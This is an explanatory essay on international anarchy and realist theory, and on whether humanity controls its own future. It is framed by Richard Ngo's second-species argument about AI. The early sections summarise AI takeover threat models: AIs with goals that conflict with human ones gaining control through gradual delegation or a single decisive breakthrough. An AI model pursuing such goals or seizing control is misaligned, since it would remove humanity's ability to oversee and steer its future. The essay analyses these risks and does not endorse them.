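# International anarchy and whether humanity controls its own future

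## What anarchy, control and a collective decision-maker mean

No authority governs humanity as a whole. The world consists of some two hundred states, none of which has to obey any other, a condition political scientists call international anarchy. Whether people can control their future in such a world is an old question. Robert Axelrod, in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), credits the political scientist Robert Gilpin with the remark that political theorists since the ancient Greeks have all asked how the human race can understand and control "the seemingly blind forces of history". The question matters for AI because many arguments that advanced AI is dangerous start from the claim that humans control the world and could lose that control to machines, which is possible only if humans have that control to begin with.

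### The second-species argument

Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) gives a detailed version of the argument. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does well across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Ngo argues that humans have more control over the world than any other species because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, and that AIs will eventually outdo humans at the tasks that maintain this control. If those AIs did not want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth, so Ngo calls this the second-species argument. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls a similar worry the gorilla problem: "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" alongside machines (quoted by AI Impacts). Joe Carlsmith's essay series *Otherness and control in the age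 of AGI* summarizes the argument as saying that AGIs would be like a second and more powerful species and that this is scary, and adds that the logic is very far from airtight.

Ngo's own version is longer. He defends the claim that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that all four of these things happen:

1. People build superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.
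2. These AIs are autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals conflict with human ones.
4. Their development leads to "them gaining control of humanity's future".

Ngo is most confident of the first premise, then the fourth, then the third, then the second, in each case supposing that the earlier ones hold. So he holds the premise about control fairly firmly. That premise also assumes that people are already in control, since his chapter on control discusses what will affect "our ability to remain in control".

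A reader who commented on that chapter objected to this, asking "Where's this 'us' coming from?" The reader expected humans to enlist AIs as allies against other humans. Each side, fearing that the other would move first, would remove constraints it would otherwise keep and take risks it would otherwise refuse. On this view, it is a mistake to picture humanity on one side and AI on the other.

Ngo doesn't expect much from human coordination either. He notes that people have not coordinated well enough to prevent global warming, even though it is well documented and gets worse gradually. The path from the behaviour of today's AI to a future danger is much harder to trace, and as long as safety has no technical solution, there are strong short-term economic reasons to ignore warnings about speculative events. He thinks consensus would be easier to reach if AI reached and passed human level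 over decades instead of weeks or months, and especially if weaker systems misbehaved in ways that would clearly be catastrophic in stronger ones. But governments, companies and nonprofits will respond differently to safety concerns, and the more of them there are at the frontier, the harder they will be to coordinate. In his conclusion, Ngo says the fourth premise depends partly on how well humans cooperate politically and economically, along with the speed of AI development, the transparency of the systems and the limits on their deployment. His "us" therefore refers to many separate parties who may or may not manage to act together.

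### Sovereigns, states and anarchy

The crowd lacks a sovereign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* gives the core meaning of sovereignty as supreme authority within a territory. Authority is a right to command and be obeyed, not just the force to compel people, and it comes from a source they acknowledge, such as a constitution. It is supreme if nothing in the territory ranks above it. The government of Pennsylvania, for example, is not supreme because the US Constitution ranks above it. The territory determines who must obey, which is everyone living within its borders, whatever their nation or faith. A sovereign can therefore make final, binding decisions within its territory and enforce them, and a state is the institution that holds this authority.

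Sovereignty also means that outsiders may not interfere in how a state governs. If that is true of every state, no authority can stand above them all. A court in Lyon can order a French company to pay a debt and send bailiffs if the company refuses, but nobody can send bailiffs to France. International anarchy is this absence of any authority above states that can make and enforce rules, and it follows from sovereignty.

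In international relations, "anarchy" means only that nothing in the international system has the power to force states to follow a particular set of rules, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. The term does not imply chaos, as it does in everyday speech. States under anarchy form alliances, trade, and make peace as well as war. They can also give up part of their authority. Many members of the European Union decide on their own defence but share control of their currencies and trade policies with the Union.

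The arrangement is also more recent than it seems. Historians have traditionally dated the system of sovereign states to the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, though a number of scholars now call that date a myth. States came to cover all the world's land only in the mid-twentieth century, as the European colonial empires broke up.

Realism is a family of theories that explain world politics as the result of states seeking security or power under anarchy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* describes the realists' world as a self-help system, in which each state has to see to its own survival because no common authority makes and enforces rules. Much of this goes back to the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679), who argued that individuals without a government live in a war of all against all, and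 that they escape it by submitting to a sovereign. Sovereigns have nobody to submit to, so the state of war continues among them. Hobbes used "war" to mean a standing disposition to fight, which is compatible with long stretches of peace. He accepted that states could sign treaties, though he seems to have expected them to honour these only so far as it suited them.

### Three senses of control

"Control" can mean at least three things, and if there is no world sovereign, who holds the control that Ngo is worried about depends on which meaning is used. The division below is this reference's own, and other writers may use the words differently.

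Humanity has causal control over its future if what humans do largely determines what happens, whether or not anyone intends the result. Drivers who get stuck in a jam on the same road each morning have this kind of control over the jam. It would vanish if they stayed at home, but none of them intends it and no single driver can end it.

Now suppose the town's employers agree to stagger their starting times and stick to the agreement. The jam shrinks, and if they had chosen other hours, the traffic would have changed to match. The employers have joint control, which means that many separate parties can together choose among possible futures, and the outcome follows their choice. Joint control takes some knowledge as well as agreement, because the employers have to understand what staggered hours will do.

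Control is unified when one agent or procedure decides for everyone and can carry the decision out, as the town council does when it closes the road. This does not require a dictator, because the procedure can be a vote and the agent can be a group. A council that forms its own judgements and aims and acts on them is a collective agent, as a state or a company can be, though whether humanity could ever be one is a much harder question.

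A world sovereign would give humanity unified control. There isn't one, so humanity lacks unified control, but that alone doesn't tell us whether it has the other two kinds.

*The Choice Transition*, an essay about the forces that shape history, comes close to the same distinction. People today have unprecedented control over the physical world, enough to put astronauts on the moon and eradicate smallpox, but a world with nuclear weapons, social media and climate change is hardly what people in the 1870s hoped for their great-great-grandchildren. Many of the forces behind such changes emerge from large-scale human interaction without anyone choosing them. The essay attributes this to limits on how well people understand long-run consequences, how much they care about them and how well they coordinate, and it treats all of these as matters of degree. On this account, humanity already has a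 little joint control and could acquire more without a single chooser. Many people with different preferences could steer the future together if they were good enough at anticipating problems and agreeing to avoid them, even if they made most decisions individually.

### How much control the argument needs

Ngo's comparison with other species requires only causal control. The fate of gorillas depends far more on what people do than on what gorillas do. Loggers, farmers, poachers and park wardens determine that fate without a common plan, and the lack of a world government does not make gorillas any safer. In these terms, the fourth premise is a forecast that events on Earth will come to depend mainly on what AIs do, which could happen with or without a world government.

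Ngo's scenarios support this reading. In one, which he takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, AIs take over companies and institutions, or people hand these to them, until society could no longer recover if its automated systems failed together. No single AI takes over the world. In another, which he associates with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one AI makes technological breakthroughs that give it enough power to take over alone. Only the second scenario ends in unified control, but Ngo counts both as a loss of human control. If many AIs can hold control in his sense without being unified, so can many humans.

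He also remarks that Christiano's scenario somewhat resembles the present, since large corporations and institutions already amass power even when most people disapprove of their goals. Unlike in that scenario, he says, human staff still exert some pressure on these organisations. He thus comes close to granting that humans today often have causal control without joint control.

Elsewhere the argument requires a stronger kind of control. Ngo warns that humanity could "lose the ability to create a valuable and worthwhile future". Deliberately creating a particular kind of future requires at least joint control. So does choosing one, even under Guive Assadi's definition in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, which counts a compromise between the dominant actors as a choice. A sceptic can answer that humanity doesn't have this ability now and therefore cannot lose it.

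A decent reply is that an ability can go unused. As long as human actions determine what happens, humans might still learn to act together, and an AI takeover would close off that possibility. But on this reply, humanity would lose a prospect of controlling its future rather than control it already has. The value of that prospect depends on whether separate states can achieve joint control at all.

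### Why two states arm when both would rather not

The main reason for doubt is the collective action problem, a situation in which each party does best by acting one way, but all would be better off if everyone acted differently. Its simplest model is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who tested it on two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two arrested accomplices. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both confess.

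Axelrod gives arms races between nations as one example. Suppose that two rival states must each decide whether to arm or to refrain, without knowing what the other will do. With the payoffs that Axelrod uses for the game, where a higher number is better, the possible results are:

| | State B refrains | State B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **State A refrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
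| **State A arms** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A state that arms alone can dictate terms to its neighbour, so it gets 5 and the neighbour gets 0. If neither arms, both are safe and save the money, so each gets 3. If both arm, they have paid for weapons that cancel each other out, and each gets 1.

If State B refrains from arming, State A gets 5 by arming and 3 by refraining. If B arms, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by refraining. Arming is better for A in both cases, so A doesn't have to guess what B will do. B faces the same payoffs, so both arm and get 1, when both could have had 3. Neither gains by disarming alone, since its payoff would drop from 1 to 0. The result is the same for any payoffs in the same order, with arming alone best, then mutual restraint, then mutual arming, then refraining alone.

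If the two leaders met and promised restraint, all four numbers would stay the same, and each state would still do better by breaking its promise. An authority with the power to punish could change the numbers. If it took 3 points from any state that armed, arming would bring 2 against a neighbour that refrained and −2 against one that armed, while refraining would still bring 3 and 0. Both states would then refrain. No such authority exists between real states. Robert Jervis argues in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that without one, cooperation that benefits a state when others cooperate may bring disaster when they don't, and that states can all end up worse off than they could be, even if all of them would be happy to keep things as they are.

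The two states have full causal control over this result, because nobody else arms them. But they lack joint control, because they could reach the outcome both prefer only by acting together, and neither can rely on the other to act.

How well the model fits real conflicts is open to dispute. The reasoning above covers a single decision, but states deal with each other repeatedly, which can make restraint worthwhile. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983), an article in the *American Political Science Review*, argues that the prisoner's dilemma is usually an inadequate model of international conflict. The model also depends on the reward of 5 for arming alone, which implies that each state would rather dominate its neighbour than live beside it in mutual restraint. Some states may not want that. *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* itself argues that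 cooperation is more likely when states have less to gain from exploiting each other. If the reward for arming alone falls from 5 to 2, the best response to restraint becomes restraint, since 3 beats 2. The best response to arming is still to arm, so the two states could both hold back or both arm, depending on what each expects of the other. To hold back, they would need some assurance about each other's plans, which requires much less than a world sovereign.

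## The realist view: competing states produce outcomes that none of them chose

Realists think states have great trouble giving one another that assurance. A government may promise restraint and mean it, but its neighbours can't be sure what it intends or who will be in power in ten years, and nobody will rescue them if they guess wrong. So states can end up in an arms race, or even a war, without anyone being wicked or stupid.

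### Hobbes on kings and Rousseau on hunters

Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), gives three causes of quarrel among people living without a common power over them: competition for gain, "diffidence" (distrust), and glory. Later realists made most use of distrust. In his account, some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Others would happily live within modest bounds, but they won't last long if they only defend themselves, so they too must attack to increase their power. A few aggressors are therefore enough to make everyone behave somewhat like aggressors. Since nobody can tell who the aggressors are, the suspicion that they exist may have the same effect.

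Hobbes doubts that individuals ever lived in a state of nature all over the world, so he points to kings as an example his readers could observe. He writes that sovereigns stand like gladiators, "having their weapons pointing, and their eyes fixed on one another", with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in their neighbours' territory. Yet he doesn't conclude that they need a ruler above them, because their subjects can farm and trade behind the forts and so avoid the misery of individuals without government. His argument about the state of nature also starts from rough equality between individuals, since the weakest man can kill the strongest by stealth or with friends. States such as Luxembourg and France aren't equal in this way.

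The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1924–2013) thought Hobbes had looked for the cause of war in the wrong place. In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), Waltz sorted explanations of war into three "images", which locate its cause in human nature, in the internal make-up of states, and in the system of states. Hobbes belongs partly to the first, because he derives conflict from the passions. *The Rousseauian roots of neorealism* (Clarkson, 2025) shows why Waltz chose Jean-Jacques Rousseau as his model for the third. Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755) begins with solitary, peaceable people who rarely meet. When floods and earthquakes squeeze them into a smaller space, they begin to compete, although their nature has not changed.

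Waltz took the story of the stag hunt from the same work. Five hungry men agree to trap a stag, which would feed all five. A hare comes within reach of one man. It would also feed him, so he grabs it, and the stag escapes through the gap he has left. Waltz grants that the man might reason that a reputation for loyalty would bring him many more stags in the longer run. But the man can also reason that if he lets the hare go, his neighbour may chase it, and he will have stayed at his post for nothing.

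The hunters are in much the same position as two states with little to gain from dominating each other, and some invented numbers show how much trust they need. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 3, a hare 2, and waiting and catching nothing 0. A hunter with one partner should stay if he thinks the partner is at least two-thirds likely to stay, because 3 × ⅔ = 2. With four partners who decide independently, he needs all four to stay, so each must be about 90 per cent reliable. With 199 partners, roughly the number each state has today, each must be 99.8 per cent reliable. Few international projects need every state, but the calculation suggests why a goal that everybody shares can still fail, and why it fails more easily when more partners are needed.

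Waltz concluded that wars occur because there is nothing to prevent them. This claim is modest because anarchy only permits war. Leaders and governments, with their own ambitions and mistakes, still decide whether to start a particular one. Clarkson argues that anarchy alone is not enough even for rivalry, because Rousseau's people also had to come into regular contact and start worrying about the future. Bolivia and Nepal have no arms race with each other, although they live under the same anarchy as India and Pakistan.

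### Waltz's theory of structure

Waltz turned this insight into a theory twenty years later, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Scholars call it neorealism or structural realism. Its main target was the realism of Hans Morgenthau, who had traced the struggle for power to human desires. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), Waltz finds two roots of conflict in Morgenthau's work. The first is that people want scarce things, which leads to a struggle even if their desires aren't evil. The second is an evil born in human beings, and Morgenthau kept drifting towards this explanation. Waltz wanted an explanation that would hold for states with ordinary motives.

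He defines the structure of any political system by three features. The first is its ordering principle, which is hierarchy within a state and anarchy between states.

The second feature is what the units do. In a hierarchy they specialise, so within a country the courts try cases and the army handles defence. States mostly duplicate one another's work. Each makes laws, collects taxes, polices its territory and defends itself, because leaving a vital task to another state would make it dependent on that state. Waltz calls states "like units" because their tasks are similar, though their ability to perform them differs enormously. This likeness holds in any anarchy, so it can't explain why one period differs from another, and he leaves it out of the comparison.

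That leaves the distribution of capabilities, meaning how many great powers there are and how strong they are relative to the rest. Waltz ignores whether states are democracies or monarchies, and whether they are friendly. In 1979 he counted two great powers, the United States and the Soviet Union. He argued that two is the safest number because each watches the other closely and relies mainly on its own strength, rather than on many shifting allies it might misjudge.

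The theory adds one assumption about motives, that states seek at least to survive. They may have many other goals, but they must survive to pursue any of them.

Waltz then explains how states with separate aims produce a pattern, by comparing the system to a market. Every baker in a town would like bread to be expensive, but each cuts prices a little to win customers from the others, so the price falls towards the cost of making bread. None of them aimed at this, but any baker who ignores it will lose money. Similarly, each state seeks advantage or safety, and when one grows threatening, others arm or form alliances against it. The result is a rough balance of power, which may well be nobody's goal. Waltz expects such balances wherever the order is anarchic and the units want to survive, even if they aren't clever.

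Two processes push states towards similar conduct. One is competition, which Waltz also describes as a kind of selection. When some states do well, others copy them or fall behind. After Prussia beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the major continental powers and Japan copied its military staff system. Britain and the United States did not, which Waltz takes as a sign that they stood outside the immediate competition. The other process is socialisation, through which newcomers adopt the group's customs because they have to deal with it. Leon Trotsky, the first Bolshevik foreign minister, expected to issue some revolutionary proclamations and then shut the ministry. But in 1922 Soviet diplomats attended an international conference at Genoa and signed a quite conventional treaty with Germany at Rapallo.

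The theory bears on control because it separates what each state decides from the outcome they all get. Waltz gives the example of a bank run. If you expect others to withdraw their money, it is prudent to withdraw yours first, even if you know the bank would survive if nobody did. He doesn't think greater awareness of the problem solves it. Each country has to look after itself, so "no one can take care of the system". He recognizes that some problems call for global solutions, but writes that "Necessities do not create possibilities", because he sees no global agency to supply those solutions.

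### Who gains more

Even a deal that benefits both sides may fail because of the problem of relative gains. Waltz argues that insecure states ask who will gain more, as well as whether both will gain. If the benefits are divided two to one, the state with the larger share might later spend the difference on weapons.

In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), the political scientist Joseph Grieco proposed that a state values a deal at *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is its own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* measures how much the state worries about the gap between the two. Suppose a trade agreement brings one country a gain of 2 and another a gain of 4. The first country values the agreement at 2 − 2*k*. If *k* is zero, as it might be between close allies, the agreement is worth the full 2. If *k* is above 1, the value is negative, and the country will turn down a deal that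 would have made it richer.

This makes cooperation harder without ruling it out. If the second country hands over 1, both gain 3, and the value of the deal no longer depends on *k*. Grieco expected states to look for balanced bargains like this. Duncan Snidal objected in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that concern about relative gains matters much less in a world of many states. A country that refuses a profitable deal because its partner would gain more also falls behind everyone else who keeps trading. The problem is therefore worst between two dominant rivals. A smaller group may not find agreement easier, because it needs less trust to hunt the stag but has more reason to quarrel over the shares.

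### The security dilemma

A state can frighten its neighbours even if it wants nothing they have. In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind. A state that fears attack acquires more power, its neighbours prepare for the worst, and their preparations seem to confirm its fears, which continues the cycle. John Herz named the problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He traced it to any setting in which connected groups live side by side "without being organized into a higher unity", and he regarded the nuclear standoff of his day as an extreme case of a very old problem.

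Robert Jervis worked out in 1978 when the dilemma is severe. He thought it depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether others can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence. The two questions together give four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Others can't tell the weapons apart** | Most dangerous: a state that wants only safety has to arm like an aggressor | The dilemma exists, but states can all be fairly safe at once |
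| **Others can tell the weapons apart** | Peaceful states can show their intentions, though aggressors may still strike | Safest: a state can protect itself without alarming anyone |

All four worlds are anarchic. On Jervis's account, then, states can change how dangerous anarchy is, for instance by choosing fortifications over missiles or letting inspectors in.

Realists often illustrate the dilemma with the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Battleships belong in the top row of the table because a fleet that can protect its own country's trade can also cut off another country's. Britain imported much of its food and believed its survival depended on command of the sea. Germany had a growing overseas trade and no way to protect it if Britain turned hostile.

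Germany moved first, with a navy law in 1898 that provided for 19 battleships and a second in 1900 that doubled the figure to 38. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the programme, wanted a fleet that could be smaller than the Royal Navy but strong enough that Britain would not risk fighting it. He assumed that Britain's quarrels with France and Russia would keep it isolated. But Britain settled its main colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and brought warships home from distant stations. In 1906 it launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was so much faster and more heavily armed than earlier battleships that it made them obsolete. Britain had far more of those older ships than anyone else, so Germany could now compete on more equal terms.

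In 1908 Germany increased its building to four large new warships a year. The next year British ministers feared that it was secretly building even faster, and the public took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". Winston Churchill, who had opposed the increase, later recalled that the Admiralty had asked for six ships and the economisers had offered four, but the government settled on eight. The fears of secret building turned out to be exaggerated. In 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to look for a way to end the race. Britain wanted Germany to slow down, and Germany wanted a promise that Britain would stay neutral in a European war. Britain refused because its neutrality might let Germany defeat France. Both countries kept building, although Germany was already shifting money to its army. When war came in 1914, Britain had about 29 of the new warships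 and Germany about 17.

Germany had spent a fortune and ended up weaker at sea than Britain, which had moved closer to Germany's enemies. Britain had kept its lead by spending money it would much rather have saved. These outcomes fit the security dilemma, but Tirpitz wanted more than safety. He hoped the fleet would force Britain to respect German ambitions overseas, so threatening Britain was part of the plan from the start. Britain's alarm was therefore partly justified, and better assurances alone would probably not have ended the race. The security dilemma explains the pace of the race and the mutual suspicion better than it explains the decision to begin.

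### How much power is enough

Realists disagree about where such races end. Waltz thinks that states want enough power to be safe, and that too much is dangerous because it unites others against them. Scholars call this defensive realism. John Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) sets out offensive realism, which starts from nearly the same assumptions: the system is anarchic, great powers can hurt one another, none can be certain of the others' intentions, all want to survive, and all act rationally. Mearsheimer concludes that a great power should take every sensible opportunity to gain strength, because it can't know how strong its rivals will be in thirty years and so can't know how much is enough. In his view, it is safest when no rival is left in its region.

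Mearsheimer doesn't expect any state to conquer the globe, since oceans make it too hard to land and supply an army against a great power. The best a state can realistically do is dominate its own region and stop others from dominating theirs. He considers the United States the only modern state to have managed this. He also expects a rising China to try the same in Asia, whatever its leaders now intend.

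Defensive realists can point to Napoleon's France, imperial Germany, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan, all of which tried to dominate their regions and provoked coalitions that defeated them. Mearsheimer answers that expansion often succeeds. He cites a count showing that the side that started a war won about 60 per cent of the time between 1815 and 1980. But that count includes many small wars against weak opponents, so it is little guide to bids to dominate a region. Those bids have a poor record apart from the American one, which met no great power in its own hemisphere. The defensive version looks stronger on this evidence, at least for great powers that border other great powers.

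Clarkson treats the two versions as closely related and notes that Waltz himself thought them compatible. But the difference matters a good deal for joint control. If states want only enough power to be safe, rivals who both feel safe can stop competing, and an agreement that keeps them both safe can last. On Mearsheimer's view, each state will keep such an agreement only until it sees a chance to get ahead.

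### How strong is selection if few states die?

Markets discipline firms by bankrupting them. If anarchy disciplines states in a similar way, states that ignore its pressures should disappear. Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) finds that half the countries on an 1816 map of the world no longer exist. Since 1945, however, states have rarely disappeared.

In 1979 Waltz remarked that few states die, while many firms do. He asked whether the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Egypt, Thailand and Uganda were more likely to be around in a hundred years than Ford, IBM, Shell, Unilever and Massey-Ferguson. He bet on the states, "perhaps even on Uganda". Uganda still exists, but the Soviet Union dissolved twelve years later, though no foreign army had conquered it.

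The low death rate of states is a problem for the market analogy. Selection works well when there are many competitors, failure is frequent, and newcomers replace the failures. The world has about two hundred states, and hardly any now die out. The elimination of states that acted differently therefore can't be the main reason states act alike today.

Fazal, in *State Death in the International System* (2004), argues that the states most vulnerable to dying are buffer states, those caught between two rivals. Each rival fears that the other will take the country in the middle, so each has a reason to take it first. This is a security dilemma in which the victim is a third state, which can die because of its location, however carefully it behaves. Poland, which Russia, Prussia and Austria had completely divided among themselves by 1795, is a mixed case. It lay between stronger neighbours, but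 its nobles had also let any single member of parliament block legislation, which helped to keep the army small. A realist could fairly say that Poland died partly because it ignored the pressures of the system.

Realists have a decent answer to the objection that states rarely die. A state can lose a war, a province or its government and still exist, and its leaders may lose their lives. In the decades after 1945, strong states that wanted to control weaker ones often replaced the government and left the borders alone, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. Fear of being replaced can discipline a government quite well. States can also copy one another without any of them dying, since general staffs can read about other countries' defeats. But this answer relies mostly on learning rather than selection, and people can learn the wrong lesson or a better one. European governments concluded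 from the wars of 1866 and 1870 that quick attacks win, and acting on that belief in 1914 ruined several of them.

A second realist answer is that states survive because they have learned to arm and to balance against rivals. This could be true, but it makes the theory hard to test. If realists treat many state deaths as evidence that anarchy is dangerous and few as evidence that states have adapted, no rate of state death could count against the theory.

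Fazal attributes much of the decline in conquest to changing norms, in particular a norm against conquest that the United States supported after 1945. Nuclear weapons and the falling economic value of land probably helped too. Realists suspect that the norm depends on the power of the states that support it and will weaken when that power does. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and its claim to annex Ukrainian provinces, showed that the norm doesn't stop a determined nuclear power, though the broad support Ukraine received suggests that breaking it still has serious consequences. If norms explain even part of the decline, states have together changed one of the most important results of anarchy without ending anarchy.

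In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz replied to critics who thought that changes of this kind had made realism obsolete. He accepted that a theory no longer applies once its conditions have gone, but argued that only changes *of* the system, not changes *in* it, would be profound enough to end realism's conditions. Better weapons, more trade and more democracies are changes in the system because they leave states with no ruler above them. This argument successfully defends his definition. But people who want to know whether humanity can steer its future care about results, and a world where states rarely conquer one another is very different from one where they often do, even if Waltz would call both anarchic.

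### Is the world really anarchic?

Other critics dispute the premise that states live in anarchy. David Lake argues in *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009) that some states exercise authority over others. A dominant state provides order and protection, and in return a subordinate state accepts some of its commands as rightful. One of his main examples is the United States and the Dominican Republic. Lake measures such relationships by, among other things, the presence of the dominant state's troops, the subordinate state's lack of other allies, and its dependence on the dominant state's currency and trade. He finds that subordinate states more often join the dominant state's wars and spend less of their income on defence. If every state had to protect itself, spending less on defence beside a far stronger neighbour would be dangerous.

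This is good evidence against the picture of two hundred gladiators. It weakens Waltz's theory less, because that theory is mostly about great powers. The United States has some authority over the Dominican Republic but none over China or Russia, and the dangerous rivalries are between states that accept no superior. Lake's work does imply that there are fewer independent parties. If many smaller states follow one of a few leaders, a bargain among the leaders might settle matters for a large part of the world.

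Helen Milner made a more conceptual objection in *The Assumption of Anarchy in International Relations Theory* (1991). Writers use "anarchy" sometimes for a lack of order and sometimes for a lack of government, and a claim that holds in one sense may fail in the other. International politics has a great deal of order. Governments vary widely in how much legitimate authority they have at home, and a country in civil war may have less order than there is between states. Milner concluded that scholars had drawn too sharp a line between domestic and international politics and had neglected how much states depend on one another.

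Realists can avoid the ambiguity by using "anarchy" to mean only a lack of government. France, China and Brazil still have no government above them. But anarchy in this sense doesn't alone imply that states must be hostile, that they can't trust one another, or that they will compete over everything. Those claims also depend on what states want, what they know and which weapons they have, and these differ from case to case. The constructivist Alexander Wendt went further, arguing that states themselves determine what anarchy means for them.

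### Great powers as managers

The last chapter of *Theory of International Politics*, "The Management of International Affairs", qualifies the claim that nobody can take care of the system. Waltz thinks that great powers sometimes act out of self-interest on problems no country can solve alone, such as pollution, poverty, population and proliferation, which he calls the four p's. The larger a state is relative to the rest, the more it suffers when the whole system goes wrong and the more it gains from fixing it, even if others contribute nothing. When there are only a few great powers, each also finds it harder to leave the job to someone else. The United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, both sponsored the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons because neither wanted more countries to have them.

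Waltz was wary of this kind of management because a power that thinks it acts for the world may confuse the world's interests with its own. He had the American war in Vietnam in mind. Still, the chapter shows that he thought joint action was possible under anarchy, and that its likelihood depended on how power is distributed.

Anarchy rules out unified control by definition. Realists argue against joint control on the grounds that states distrust each other, compare gains, and often can't tell defence from attack, and that a friendly government may not last. How serious these obstacles are depends on weapons, geography, information and the number of parties, all of which people can sometimes change. Waltz himself wrote in a 1986 reply to his critics that structures "shape and shove" states without determining what they do, and that states can successfully resist the pressure.

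The joint control that his managers might achieve would also belong to very few people. In 1979, two governments, one of which had never faced a free election, would have settled the largest questions between them. Everyone else could have influenced events and bargained over smaller matters, much as Hobbes's subjects did behind their king's forts.

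## Whether competition will decide the long-run future

Waltz described how competition pushes states to conform over decades. Assadi, writing at the Center for the Governance of AI, considers what it might do over thousands of years or more. He worries that humanity could avoid extinction and keep AI under control, yet still end up with a future that hardly anyone wanted.

### What counts as an unchosen future

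Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition has pushed the world onto a course that hardly anyone would choose. The definition compares that future with the one that the actors who were dominant before the competition began would have deliberately chosen if they could. The future is evolutionary if the two differ significantly and persistently, though it could still be good.

Assadi counts a compromise as a way of choosing the future. Suppose one great power wants to settle the whole galaxy, another wants to leave it untouched, and they agree to settle a tenth of it. Neither gets what it wanted, but both prefer the deal to a fight. If he didn't count such deals, almost every shared decision would be a failure to choose. His standard therefore requires joint control rather than a single ruler. It also requires only the dominant actors to agree, so two superpowers could choose humanity's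 future without consulting anyone else.

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" only if uncontrolled competition continues in it. Competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections, doesn't count. Extinction doesn't either, although a nuclear war, for example, could also result from a collective action problem.

### How farming spread

Assadi's main historical example is farming. Farming feeds more people than hunting and gathering on the same land, so farming communities grew larger and tended to win when they clashed with hunter-gatherers over it. The hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. After thousands of years, nearly everyone lived by farming, although early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers.

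The American geographer Jared Diamond called the adoption of agriculture "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi answers that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it for the world as a whole. Each band could decide only whether to plant crops itself.

He calls this a plausible reading of the evidence, though some foragers may well have taken up farming because they liked it. But if the account is roughly right, competition can transform human life without anyone's consent. It is less clear how much this implies about a world with telephones and treaties, since, as Assadi points out, Stone Age people had no means of coordinating globally.

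### Who drives technology

Better communication may help less than one would hope. The economist Robin Hanson gave dozens of talks on his book *The Age of Em*, about a future economy of evolved machine minds. Listeners often told him that this future couldn't happen because most people would reject it. In *No One Rules The World*, Hanson replies that they are treating history as a weighted average of what people want, when people only dimly understand their options and coordinating takes large organisations that are often weak, expensive and out of control. New technology has mostly appeared whenever someone somewhere wanted it enough, whatever everyone else thought.

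The claim that competition will mostly decide the long-run future allows for exceptions. For instance, countries with very different politics have adopted similar rules on human cloning. But cloning people would give a country little advantage over its rivals, so countries lose fairly little by restricting it.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe told the podcast 80,000 Hours that military and economic competition forces people to adopt new technologies. When one group gains an advantage from a technology, the others have to adopt it or lose resources to that group. His theory responds to critics of technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than people's choices do. These critics often say that a technology only gives people a new option.

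Dafoe's main example is Japan. After 1600 its new rulers, the Tokugawa shoguns, gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. Guns never vanished completely, but a feudal society with samurai at the top lasted more than two hundred years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon, and gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop. Within about fifteen years the old regime had fallen, and its successors set out to learn all they could from the West. Dafoe concludes that Japan's choice lasted only until stronger countries decided to interfere.

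Dafoe picked Japan because it is an unusually clear case, so it is better evidence of how the mechanism works than of how common it is. Elsewhere, people often respond to a threat before it arrives. Dafoe compares this to aircraft design, where engineers test wings in a wind tunnel instead of crashing aeroplanes. Governments can imagine a defeat and reform to avoid it, which helps explain how competition could discipline states even though few of them cease to exist.

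Large-scale data give this view some support. *Rise of the War Machines* examines pre-industrial societies over almost 10,000 years. World population, contact between regions, and advances such as iron-working and horse riding strongly predicted changes in military technology, while the size and sophistication of individual states played no major role. Yet competition can't explain everything. Gunpowder came from China, and armies across Eurasia used it expertly, but Europeans developed it furthest. *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* attributes their lead to political incentives and military conditions as well as to competition. Competition may make it likely that somebody will develop a useful weapon without determining who does so or how they use it.

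### Why the present may be an exception

Much of the modern world doesn't look like the work of ruthless competition. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, though nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi suspects that relaxing these limits could make those countries more competitive, since they would have more energy without the medical bills and lost working hours that pollution causes. Some constitutions and many features of world religions have lasted for centuries without obviously helping anyone to compete.

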